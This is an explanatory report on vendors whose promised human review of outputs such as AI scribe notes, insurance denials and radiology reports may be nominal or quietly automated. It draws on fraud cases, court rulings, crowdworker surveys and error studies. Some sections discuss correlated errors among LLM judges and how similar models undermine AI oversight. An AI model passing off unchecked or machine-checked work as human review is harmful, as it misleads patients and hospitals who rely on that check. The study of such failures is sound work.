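# When a Vendor's Promised Human Review Is Automated: The Risk to Hospitals and Other Customers

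## What does a vendor promise when it says a human reviews the output?

Hospitals have long paid outside companies to do paperwork, such as typing up doctors' dictation and coding charts for billing. Software now writes much of the first draft, and many vendors promise that a qualified person checks the result before the hospital receives it. This vendor assurance may appear in a contract, a sales document or a label on the product. The hospital sees only the finished document, not the promised human review, and may not be able to tell from the document whether anyone reviewed it.

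The wording of the promise matters, for example with AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a draft clinical note. Scribe-X's current product page, *AI Medical Scribing with Expert Human Review*, says a professional scribe reviews every note for accuracy, terminology and completeness before it reaches the hospital's electronic health record. This is fairly exact about who does the review, when it happens and how many notes it covers (some vendors might check only a sample), but it doesn't specify whether the scribe listens to the recording. A scribe who only reads the draft can spot an impossible dose, but can't tell that the software left out the patient's mention of chest pain.

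Looser phrases such as "human in the loop" can mean that the hospital's own doctor reviews the output, on the hospital's time. When Nuance, a speech-recognition company that Microsoft owns, launched a fully automated scribe in 2023, its executives told Fierce Healthcare that the clinician always has the final sign-off.

### One note and the people who rely on it

Suppose a phone on a doctor's desk records a patient's visit. Augmedix's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US regulators for 2023, describes how the scribe vendor, since absorbed by its competitor Commure, turned such recordings into notes. Speech-recognition software produced a transcript that separated the speakers, and language models turned the transcript into a structured note. In the cheapest version of the product, the clinician received the draft within minutes, with no check by the vendor. In a more expensive version, Go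 Assist, one of the company's medical documentation specialists edited and reviewed the note and placed it in the chart within four hours. Hospitals using Go Assist relied on the specialist, who had the recording to work from.

The clinician then reads the note and signs it, which is meant to catch errors the vendor's reviewer missed. Vendors sell their review partly as a way to make this second check lighter. Augmedix, for example, wrote that its specialists deliver notes that "need minimal clinician review". A doctor who relies on that claim reads the note quickly, believing that someone at the vendor has already read it carefully. If the vendor stops its human review without notice, the doctor has no reason to slow down, and that quick read becomes the only human check on the note.

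In *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) doubt that the clinician's check is dependable even on its own. The clinician reviews the output from memory after the visit, often after seeing several similar patients, and text with omissions or small changes in meaning still reads plausibly. The paper is a viewpoint article that draws on human-factors research to explain how clinicians could miss errors, but it doesn't count how many they miss.

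Once the note is signed, other clinicians and billers rely on it. The next clinician may read that a patient is stopping her blood-pressure tablets when her doctor had only wondered aloud about it. Preston and colleagues describe this type of error, in which a tentative discussion becomes a definite action in the text, and point out that later readers are badly placed to catch it because they have no access to the consultation. Billing uses the same text, and some products automate that step too. Commure's *A Clinical Documentation Platform that Listens, Codes, Cues, and Connects* advertises a tier with "autonomous" assignment of the procedure and diagnosis codes on which American insurers pay. An examination that the note-writing software invented can therefore be billed.

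The patient, finally, relies on everyone. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents that bear on AI scribes, 13 of them written specifically about the technology. One was a leaflet in which the Royal Devon, an English hospital trust, assures patients that clinicians will "always review the notes". Atiku's "drafting fiction" is the assumption he found running through this material, that machine text stays a mere draft until a clinician authenticates it. The documents agree on the duty to check and mostly leave the time for checking undefined. (He coded them alone, and chose English-language documents for relevance, so the study maps official expectations and can't tell how clinicians behave.)

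So the only people who can compare the note with what was said are the vendor's reviewer, if he has the recording; the clinician, while she remembers the visit; and the patient, if she reads the note. Everyone else has to trust that one of them did. A hospital can also have one supplier for the draft and another for the check. ScribeEMR's *AI Clinical Notes*, for example, offers trained scribes on top of other vendors' software, including Nuance's.

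### Who else buys on these terms

Vendors also promise human review of other work they sell to hospitals. A transcript should be checked against the recording, and a billing code against the chart. A translated discharge leaflet should be checked against the original, though the nurse who hands it out may be unable to read one of the languages. A radiologist should review a report on an X-ray or scan by looking at the image. Whoever reviews a reply to a patient's message should read both the question and the patient's record.

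Outside medicine, insurers buy summaries of claim files, public agencies buy translations and transcripts of hearings, and employers buy screening reports on job applicants. AI developers and researchers buy training data made up of answers or labels that are valuable because people produced or checked them.

### Four situations that look alike on delivery

When a document arrives marked as reviewed, any of these may have happened:

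- A person compared the work with its source and corrected it.
- A person signed or clicked approval without examining it, which is nominal review.
- The vendor replaced the person with software and let the customer go on believing in the person, which is undisclosed automated review.
- A subcontractor or an individual worker gave the task to software, and the vendor doesn't know.

Nominal review can be fraud, as when the Georgia radiologist Rajashakher Reddy signed reports on images he had not looked at. It can also happen without bad faith. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) describes reviewers who are responsible for a check but lack the time, knowledge or authority to do it. The paper develops this idea from 64 Reddit discussions among nurses and other health workers and proposes it for testing, but does not measure how common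 the problem is. It concerns hospital staff, but a vendor's employees could face the same problem. Augmedix told investors that its specialists would need less and less effort per note as the technology improved, so each could serve more clinicians. That may be a genuine efficiency gain. But review can also shrink gradually, say from ten minutes a note to thirty seconds, without anyone ever having to announce that it has stopped.

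In one well-documented case, a vendor openly replaced human review with automation. Human reviewers checked the notes from Nuance's original scribe, DAX, which reached the medical record within four hours. Nuance (2023) then announced DAX Express as a "fully automated" application, and Healthcare Dive reported that it removed the human check and returned results in seconds. Nuance gave the new process a new name, and its executives still recommended the older service for long or complicated visits where a physician might want human review. A vendor that automates review without disclosing it makes the same engineering change but keeps the old name and the old assurance.

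The best evidence on workers who quietly pass their tasks to software comes from crowdsourcing, where researchers pay large numbers of people online to do small tasks. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had used crowdsourcing to collect free-text answers. Forty-four of the 100 had seen responses they believed came from a large language model (LLM). The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had failed to notice. Earlier studies cited in the paper put LLM use among crowdworkers at 30 to 40%. Many of the researchers had hired crowdworkers for what amounts to review, since the most common purpose of their studies was to evaluate model outputs.

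These figures don't transfer directly to medical documentation. Crowdworkers are mostly anonymous and earn by the task, whereas a scribe company may employ, train and supervise its reviewers. The survey also drew mainly on language-technology researchers who chose to answer. But the difficulty of detecting the substitution does carry over. The researchers relied mostly on AI-like writing style and suspiciously fast completion to spot it, and Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell authentic human answers from LLM-assisted ones in this setting. Nine respondents said they had used generative AI on the survey itself.

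An honest vendor can give a false assurance. The vendor knows that a reviewer logged in, kept the file open for six minutes and sent back an edited version. But a reviewer who pastes the draft into a chatbot, waits, and returns the chatbot's corrections leaves much the same traces. The vendor has hired a person and sincerely tells the hospital that a person checks every note, when in fact the chatbot did the checking. Each further subcontractor makes the vendor's knowledge more indirect. The hospital can therefore be right that its vendor is acting in good faith and still be wrong about who did the review.

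### When automation is a fair substitute

Software might do the checking well. The customer needs to know its catch rate, the share of errors reaching a reviewer that the reviewer corrects. If a batch of notes contains 20 errors and the reviewer corrects 15, the catch rate is 75% and the miss rate is 25%. Human reviewers miss errors too, so a vendor would do nothing wrong by switching to software if it measured the software's catch rate on the hospital's kind of notes, found it at least as high as its staff's, and told the hospital about the change. Unverified automation is a check by software whose catch rate nobody has measured on the work in question, so neither the vendor nor the customer has grounds for calling it excellent, even though it may be.

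An accuracy figure for the drafting software doesn't show how many of its errors a second program would find. Even a scribe that gets 99% of statements right still makes some. A large buyer, at least, can test these tools on its own work. Kaiser Permanente's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* describes a 10-week pilot that the American health system ran in early 2024, with its own quality-assurance feedback loop, before it deployed an AI scribe across its eight regions. The pilot tested AI-assisted notes, not an automated reviewer, but a hospital could test a reviewer in a similar way.

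A catch rate measured on one vendor's drafts may not hold for another's, because two systems can make mistakes on the same items more often than chance would produce. These are called correlated errors. For example, the drafting model turns "I don't take aspirin" into "takes aspirin", and the checking model, working from the same faulty transcript, lets it through. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation among ten LLM judges, which are models that grade or check other systems' output. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and the ten together carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for correlated observations gives the same figure, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

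The choice of checking model matters because models can share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially higher error correlation between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, so the problem is greater when a vendor drafts and checks with one supplier's models. Buying a better model may help less than hoped, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models also made more similar errors.

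Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. For example, a tired doctor might sign a fluent AI note containing a dose she would have questioned if a colleague had written it. The bias affects the vendor's reviewers as well as the hospital's clinicians, so even when a person does review the output, they may catch fewer errors than the customer expects.

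### Why vendors are tempted to drop the reviewer

Reviewers are expensive. One customer told Elion, a research site for buyers of health technology, that automated DAX cost half as much as the human-edited service. In Augmedix's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Earnings Conference Call* (2024), the finance chief put the gross margin above 60% on the automated product and at 55 to 60% on the asynchronous human-reviewed one. The automated product also sells for less, so the difference in margins understates the saving. A vendor that dropped the reviewer but still charged the reviewed price would keep the whole saving.

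Competition also pushes vendors to automate the review. Commure's *Medical Transcription in 2026* (2026) advertises a self-service scribe that costs $59 a month and produces charts in 43 seconds. These are Commure's own marketing figures, but a rival that promises human review has to compete with them, and a person can't check a note against a recording in 43 seconds.

Augmedix was delivering about 70,000 notes a week at the end of 2023. If each note got a separate five-minute review (an assumption, for scale), the work would take about 5,800 hours a week, or about 146 full-time reviewers. One-minute reviews would take about 29. A vendor that wins a large hospital chain has to recruit and train reviewers in proportion to the added notes, or find a way to need fewer of them.

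Vendors also have a reason to keep human reviewers. Augmedix's chief executive said that the company built its reviewed tier because customers had told it that doctors lacked time and that the technology struggled with complex visits. Hospitals will pay extra for human review, and a vendor caught faking it would risk losing that income. The incentive to automate is also not evidence that any particular company has secretly done so. But if a hospital that tracks its suppliers by price and turnaround noticed any change after a secret switch, it would see an improvement, because notes would arrive sooner at the same price or a lower one. The extra errors would go unnoticed in the charts.

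## Where has promised human judgement turned out to be missing?

Five cases from medicine, insurance, public benefits, ride-hailing and research illustrate how this substitution happens and how it comes to light. They differ in how much has been proved. A jury decided the first, but the second is still in court, and most of its critics' claims remain allegations.

### Reddy Solutions: reports on images no doctor had seen

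Rajashakher Reddy, the Georgia radiologist mentioned above, ran Reddy Solutions, which read X-rays and other images for hospitals in the south-eastern United States. Most of these hospitals had no full-time radiologist. Their staff took the images, and a Reddy Solutions radiologist was supposed to open each one remotely, interpret it, and sign and return a report. More than a dozen hospitals bought this service, according to the US Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Guilty of Fraudulently Passing Off Diagnoses Prepared by Non-Physician Employees* (2011).

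From May 2007 to January 2008, Reddy's signature went on thousands of reports about images that neither he nor any other doctor had examined. The US Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011) describes how he had technicians, called radiology practice assistants, look at the images and write the reports. The technicians weren't qualified to interpret images, and they cost a fraction of what a radiologist would have. Sometimes Reddy logged in only to sign the reports, and at other times employees signed for him using his password.

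Prosecutors proved this largely from computer records. Reddy signed over 70,000 reports in eight months but viewed images fewer than 5,900 times. He therefore looked at no more than about one study in twelve, even if each viewing was of a different study. Dozens of reports were signed under his name while he was on aeroplanes without internet access.

The 70,000 reports in eight months averaged about 290 a day, or one every five minutes around the clock. That volume should have been suspicious, but no single hospital received them all. Spread evenly over a dozen hospitals, they come to about 24 a day each, an unremarkable workload for a radiologist. The US Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Indicted for Fraudulent Medical Practices* (2009) notes that the indictment alleged no fraud in the reports signed by other doctors at the company. So a hospital could get a properly read report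 and an unread one from the same supplier, and could tell them apart only by the signature.

When investigators demanded the logs of who had opened which image, Reddy told employees to destroy them and fabricate new ones showing that he had viewed the images. Access records are therefore good evidence of review only if the vendor can't rewrite them. The jury convicted him on 31 counts of fraud and one of obstruction, and acquitted him on five counts of wire fraud. He received four and a half years in prison and had to pay $919,000 in restitution.

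The Justice Department's accounts don't describe his defence, identify any patient injured by a wrong report, or count the assistants' mistakes. Officials said patients were put at risk, which is fair, since an unqualified reader may well miss a tumour on a mammogram. But the harm shown was financial, because the buyers had paid for a doctor's interpretation and received a technician's.

### Cigna: a doctor's signature on denials in bulk

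Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, employs doctors as "medical directors". Their job includes deciding whether a treatment was medically necessary, which determines whether the health plan pays for it. Members suing the company allege that its policies promised them a decision by a medical director, and that software made the decision instead.

ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported the story in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), drawing on internal records and accounts from former employees. Cigna made a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which it would pay for each. Its software, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks the procedure and diagnosis codes on a claim against that list. Cigna pays if they match; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical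 director, who signs the denial.

ProPublica reported that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. In two months of 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor described clicking through 50 denials in ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims.

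Former Cigna executives said that denying a claim in the ordinary way, with a nurse and then a doctor reviewing it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had been paying for many cheap tests. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to deny some 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. At a few hundred dollars each, individual reviews would have cost more than the denials saved.

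ProPublica's example of harm is Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. The medical director who signed his denial letter denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. The test had confirmed a deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying he had no previously documented deficiency. Cigna paid only after an outside reviewer found the test medically necessary, seven months after the blood was drawn.

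We can't infer from one reversed denial how many of the other 300,000 were wrong. We can't infer it from the number of appeals either, because Cigna itself estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The company could have been denying mostly claims that its plans didn't cover, as Muney maintains, or many valid ones, and it would have received few appeals either way.

Cigna rejects most of this account. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PxDx as simple sorting technology for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The company says that it uses PxDx only after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. It also says that 94% of the claims are paid automatically. That figure is compatible with ProPublica's. If the other 6% were denied, 300,000 denials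 would mean that PxDx processed about five million claims in those two months. The dispute is about that 6%, since nobody expected a doctor to review the claims that were paid automatically.

Cigna Healthcare (2023) also insisted that the software was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx was an "algorithm", but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The software's label makes little difference to a member who was promised a doctor's decision.

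The more important disagreement is over what counts as review. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions for the judge, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate without offering another. It said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before they approved a denial. A doctor doesn't need the patient's file to check whether two codes match, but if she looks at the same codes as the software, she can catch little beyond a malfunction. She will miss the patient whose history justifies the test, and catching such cases is presumably why members would want a doctor to decide.

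#### Where the lawsuit stands

The members filed their suit in July 2023. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the PxDx claims of three of the six named plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer had stated under oath that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter, and that Cigna had not sent one to these three. They had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge accepted that PxDx had not been used on their insurance claims. These plaintiffs had been suspicious enough to sue but unable to tell which process had denied them.

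A fourth plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, did allege receiving a letter that mentioned PxDx. He said he learned what Cigna was doing only when he read ProPublica's article, about five years after Cigna denied his claim. Cigna says its letters give the specific reasons for a denial and explain how to appeal.

The court dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the unpaid benefits. According to Cigna, this was because they could point to nothing in their plans that required it to cover the claims. But the judge let two other claims continue, one for breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to run the plan in its members' interest) and one under California's unfair-competition law. He did so in view of Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). A customer who cannot show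 that the output was wrong can therefore still have an arguable case that the promised judgement was missing.

One more plaintiff withdrew in August 2026, leaving two (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October the remaining plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of three million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Both sides proposed that Cigna reply in January 2027, and the court had earlier set the trial for November 2027. More than three years after the suit began, nobody has ruled on how long the doctors looked at each claim or what they saw.

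A parallel suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes a similar suit in Minnesota over nH Predict, an algorithm that UnitedHealth allegedly used to deny care. That suit has survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information.

### Michigan: fraud findings with and without staff

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraudulent benefit claims. No vendor had promised claimants a human check, so the case fits the pattern less closely than the first two. But someone who receives an official finding of deliberate fraud will naturally assume that an official has looked at the file, and in many cases none had. MiDAS compared records, sent the claimant a questionnaire, and could issue the finding by itself if no answer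 came back in time. Some claimants never saw the questionnaire because the agency had posted it to an online account they no longer used.

The agency demanded that claimants repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it collected by taking wages and tax refunds. Claimants' appeals, lawsuits and a state audit exposed the problem. The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015, then reviewed its past findings to see which ones it could defend.

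The results, which the agency announced in August 2017, are unusual because they separate the findings that software made alone from those in which staff took part. The agency reversed 85% of about 40,200 fully automated findings. It reversed 44% of about 22,600 findings with some staff involvement. (The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered about 22,400 automated findings.)

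The difference between 85% and 44% would measure the value of a human reviewer only if the two groups of cases had been alike to begin with. If they had been, 850 of every 1,000 people the software flagged would have been innocent and 150 guilty. For 44% of the staff's findings to be wrong, the staff would have had to uphold the findings against about 118 innocent people along with the 150 guilty ones, since 118 / 268 is 44%. They would have cleared the other 732 innocent people, catching about 86% of the software's false accusations.

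But the groups were probably not alike. The software tended to decide alone when a claimant hadn't answered the questionnaire, whereas an answer gave the staff something to read. People who never saw the questionnaire may have been innocent more often than people who replied. If so, part of the difference would have existed even if the staff had done nothing useful. "Some staff involvement" could also mean anything from a proper investigation to a single click. And a reversal doesn't always mean the finding was wrong, because the agency might drop a finding for lack of evidence even when the claimant had cheated.

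Still, staff helped make the second group of findings in the comparison, and the agency had to withdraw almost half of them. A hospital that learns only that a human was "involved" in checking its notes therefore shouldn't assume the check was good.

The state defended itself in court for years and twice lost at the Michigan Supreme Court on whether claimants could sue for damages. In 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle the main class action.

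### Uber and Ola: what a court wanted to see

Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud, which cut them off from their work. The company said that people had made the decisions, and that the software only produced a signal, which employees on a specialist risk team then investigated. With the help of a drivers' union, the drivers went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, to find out how Uber had made the decisions. European data-protection law gives people extra rights when a decision about them is fully automated, so the case depended on whether Uber's employees had played a real part in the decisions.

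In 2021, a lower court took Uber's description of its human review at face value, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required more evidence. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and there was no sign that they had talked to the drivers before closing the accounts. The judges concluded that the human contribution was little more than a symbolic act and ordered Uber to explain the decisions to the drivers. In a parallel judgment on Ola, another ride-hailing company, the same court also treated scores estimating how likely a driver was to commit fraud as automated decision-making.

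Uber maintained that human reviewers had made the decisions, and pointed out that the lower court had agreed. Uber may be right. The appeal court found only that Uber had given it too little reason to believe that the risk team's work affected the outcome, not that the team was fictitious. For hospitals, the most useful lesson is that a vendor can truthfully say it employs reviewers, and even name them, without showing that they know enough to spot a mistake or that they ever overrule the software. In guidance on the same law, European regulators say the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, so even a full-time reviewer who approves every output could fail that test.

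### Crowdworkers: paid for human answers

The fifth case involves language models directly. Researchers pay crowdworkers to learn what people think or how they judge a text. The estimate mentioned above, that 30 to 40% of crowdworkers used language models, comes from a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 34% of participants on Prolific, a crowdwork platform, said they used such models for open-ended questions. Velutharambath and colleagues cite both figures. The figures can't show whether the practice has grown, because they come from different methods and the self-reported one may well be too low, as some workers won't admit to using the models.

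Velutharambath and colleagues' survey ran from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed model-written answers, 41 had expected them, and 31 of those 41 had taken precautions. The most common precaution was warning workers about using language models, which 21 researchers did. Nineteen included questions that test whether a worker is paying attention, and ten blocked copying and pasting. All 31 still found model-written answers, though some of the precautions may have reduced the number of such answers.

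The researchers relied heavily on suspicion to discover AI use. Only nine of the 44 said workers had told them about using an AI tool, and five had used detection software. Six kept the suspect answers in their data without treating them differently, so people who later rely on those studies cannot know that some of the "human" answers may have come from a machine.

The survey collected researchers' opinions about the harm but didn't measure it. Of the 127 who commented, 29 worried about whether results would still be valid, and 24 said model-written answers were more alike than people's. This similarity matters particularly for review, because workers who paste a grading task into the same model bring back correlated errors, and their agreement looks like independent confirmation.

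Nobody asked the workers for their side. Some may have a good defence, because a fast worker who writes fluent, impersonal prose can look like a chatbot. Seventeen of the 44 researchers rejected submissions on suspicion, and Velutharambath and colleagues warn that penalising people on such unreliable signals is itself an ethical problem. A few respondents thought using a model was acceptable if the worker disclosed it.

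### Why nobody knows how common this is

None of these five cases involves a hospital's AI vendor that promised human reviewers and secretly replaced them with a language model. Recent reports about AI in hospitals that sound similar tend to concern other issues. The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help* describes a union's complaint that Montefiore, a New York hospital, used AI software to replace a dozen nurses who had reviewed charts for insurance purposes. It also describes a lawsuit alleging that staff at the Mayo Clinic deleted unflattering test results for an AI assistant. Montefiore calls the union's claims inaccurate, and Mayo says it is committed to responsible AI. Both disputes are about a hospital's own use of AI, not about a supplier misleading a hospital over who checked the supplier's work.

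The lack of a known case is little reassurance, because such a substitution probably wouldn't come to light. Cigna's process became public because former employees talked and someone shared internal records. Reddy's left a record of signatures from aeroplanes. Bloomberg Law's *Nurse Practitioner’s Fraud, Kickback Convictions Hold on Appeal* (2025) reports that Sherley Beaufils, a nurse practitioner in Georgia, attested to patient assessments she had never made and signed orders in impossibly short clusters. We mostly hear about people who were careless or did this on an enormous scale. A vendor could avoid suspicious timing by having its software wait a plausible six minutes before returning each note.

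A year without a scandal is weak evidence that no vendor has secretly replaced its reviewers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 20 vendors had done so, and that each had a 5% chance of being exposed in a given year. The chance that none of them would be exposed that year is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If each had only a 1% chance of exposure, it would be about 82%.

We can't use the crowdwork figures to estimate how many vendors cheat or how many medical notes go unreviewed. None of the figures describes vendors, and a researcher who noticed model-written answers might have seen one among a thousand. An estimate would require a representative sample of vendors' deliveries and a reliable way to find out who checked each one. Vendors have little reason to open their records for this, and as we saw, some may not know who did the checking.

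Even researchers, who are expected to document their methods, often leave out important details about the people whose judgements they rely on. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues examined 1,603 natural language processing papers, published between 2018 and 2025, that used human judgements for 2,667 separate tasks. The papers often reported how annotators were recruited and how much material they labelled, but frequently omitted whether they were trained, how well they knew the language, and how much they agreed with one another. These omissions were especially common when people were evaluating a model's output, which is the task closest to a vendor's review. Reporting has improved, but many of the papers still didn't include enough information for a reader to tell whether the annotators were suited to the job. A hospital usually has even less information,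 because its vendor doesn't publish its review methods.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also replaced human reviewers with a language model, but openly. Reading papers by hand was slow and expensive (the first 41 took about €6,300 worth of staff time), so they had a model extract the information from the rest. Before relying on it, they compared its answers with labels that people had agreed on after discussion. The model scored 0.606, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two human annotators working separately had scored 0.585 against each other. Neither number is high, and agreement with a human consensus doesn't prove accuracy. But their readers know that software did most of the reading and roughly how well it performed.

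## How many errors does a real human reviewer catch?

The lack of a human reviewer hurts a hospital only if the draft contains errors that a person would have corrected. AI scribes do make errors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, tested scribes before putting them on an approved list for doctors. The agency gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals checked the notes the software produced.

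All 20 scribes that Supply Ontario later approved made mistakes. Nine invented content, such as a blood test that nobody on the recording had mentioned or a finding of "no masses". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

These figures count the products that made errors. With only two recordings, we can't tell whether a scribe that got one drug wrong does so in every second note or every thousandth. The software has probably changed as well, since Supply Ontario's list dates from April 2025. But the vendors processed the recordings themselves, out of the evaluators' sight, and only had to sign a statement that they hadn't edited the notes. The auditors point out that a vendor could have run each recording several times. Accuracy was worth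 only 20 of the 530 points, against 159 for a presence in Ontario, and a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. Supply Ontario rejected the auditors' advice to give accuracy more weight, but agreed to set minimum scores in future.

A working group at the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, called the inaccuracies a manageable risk, provided that buyers are disciplined and a human reviews the notes. That is reasonable, but it relies heavily on a review that Ontario didn't enforce. Doctors received guidelines on reviewing the notes, but the software didn't have to make them confirm they had. Supply Ontario says it will look into whether future contracts could require this confirmation.

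### People and AI scribes on the same recordings

In April 2026, Ashok Reddy (not the Georgia radiologist) and colleagues published a comparison of AI scribes with human note takers in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They worked with the Veterans Health Administration. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing which ones humans had written.

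The human notes scored higher in all five cases. In a case of acute low back pain, they averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes averaged 20.3, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. Some recordings were difficult. Two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

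The scores cover organisation and usefulness as well as accuracy, so we can't tell from the 23-point gap how many errors the AI notes contained. The clinicians also wrote their notes from scratch, which is a different job from correcting a draft. But they worked from the recording, as a vendor's reviewer should, and evidently made better use of it than the software did.

Other comparisons favour the software more. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology in an outpatient context* reports average scores of 37.06 out of 40 for AI notes and 34.6 for clinicians' own notes on the same appointments. It compared only 18 pairs of notes, though, and the AI notes scored slightly lower on accuracy. According to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, Morey and colleagues compared an AI scribe with human scribes in 710 emergency visits and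 found that the notes were of similar quality for adults, but the AI notes were worse for children.

Doctors who use these products in their daily work also notice errors. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a randomised trial of two commercial scribes, clinicians said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". A scribe's note can be better organised than one a busy doctor would write and still need someone to check the drug names.

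### What transcriptionists caught in dictated notes

The most direct measurement of a vendor's human review is older than these products. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley et al., 2018) examined 217 notes (discharge summaries, office notes and operation reports) that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at two American health systems, one in Boston and one in Colorado. Nuance's speech-recognition software transcribed each dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it.

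The researchers compared the text at each stage with their own transcript, which a student made by playing the recording repeatedly at different speeds. They marked every discrepancy, and two practising physicians decided which ones were clinically significant. An error counted as significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's future care, either directly through a treatment decision or indirectly through a billing error or a lawsuit. For example, the software turned "Rapamune 4 mg", a drug that prevents organ rejection, into "Verapamil 4 mg", a heart drug.

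| Version of the note | Errors of all kinds per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 7.4 | 468 | 138 of 217 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 of 217 (14.7%) |
| After the doctor's signature | 0.3 | 21 | 17 of 217 (7.8%) |

The transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors by about 91%, and the doctors then removed about half of the rest. These are net figures, because reviewers also add mistakes (one transcriptionist typed "hom" for "him"). About one signed note in 13 still contained a clinically significant error after two people had supposedly checked it.

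The doctors may not have been much worse reviewers than the transcriptionists. They saw only the errors that the transcriptionists had missed, which were probably harder to catch. They also often had to check notes from a fading memory, since half of the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature and one waited 146 days.

Still, some doctors seem hardly to have read what they signed. When a transcriptionist couldn't make out a word, she left a blank with question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three instances the missing word was clinically significant. These gaps were the easiest to notice because the transcriptionist had marked them.

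Two of the study's annotators, whose only task was to find errors, independently marked up the same 33 documents, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the errors that only one of them found were minor, but about a fifth involved clinical information. The study's error counts are therefore probably a little low. They may also make the transcriptionists look more accurate than they were, because the student who made the reference transcript had access to the transcriptionist's version and could have repeated some of its mishearings.

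### What has changed since 2016

Speech recognition has improved since Zhou and colleagues collected their notes. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 studies of software that produces clinical records. One study tested ten speech-recognition systems on dictated orthodontic notes, and the best commercial system got 5.4% of words wrong. Professional human transcribers get about 6% wrong on the usual benchmark. But a low average error rate can include serious mistakes. One of the ten systems changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes.

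The larger change is that the software now composes the note. In 2016 the doctor composed it aloud, and the transcriptionist only had to make the text match. With an AI scribe, a language model selects which parts of the conversation go in the note and how to phrase them. The reviewer has to judge whether the summary is fair as well as whether the words are right, which takes more medical knowledge than typing does.

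The errors have also become harder to notice. Zhou and colleagues found transcripts in which one patient was "driving an Academy" (a Camry) and another needed "cereal" (serial) anoscopy. A transcriptionist can tell these are wrong without replaying the recording. But when a language model invents a normal examination, it writes the same sentence a doctor would write after a real one.

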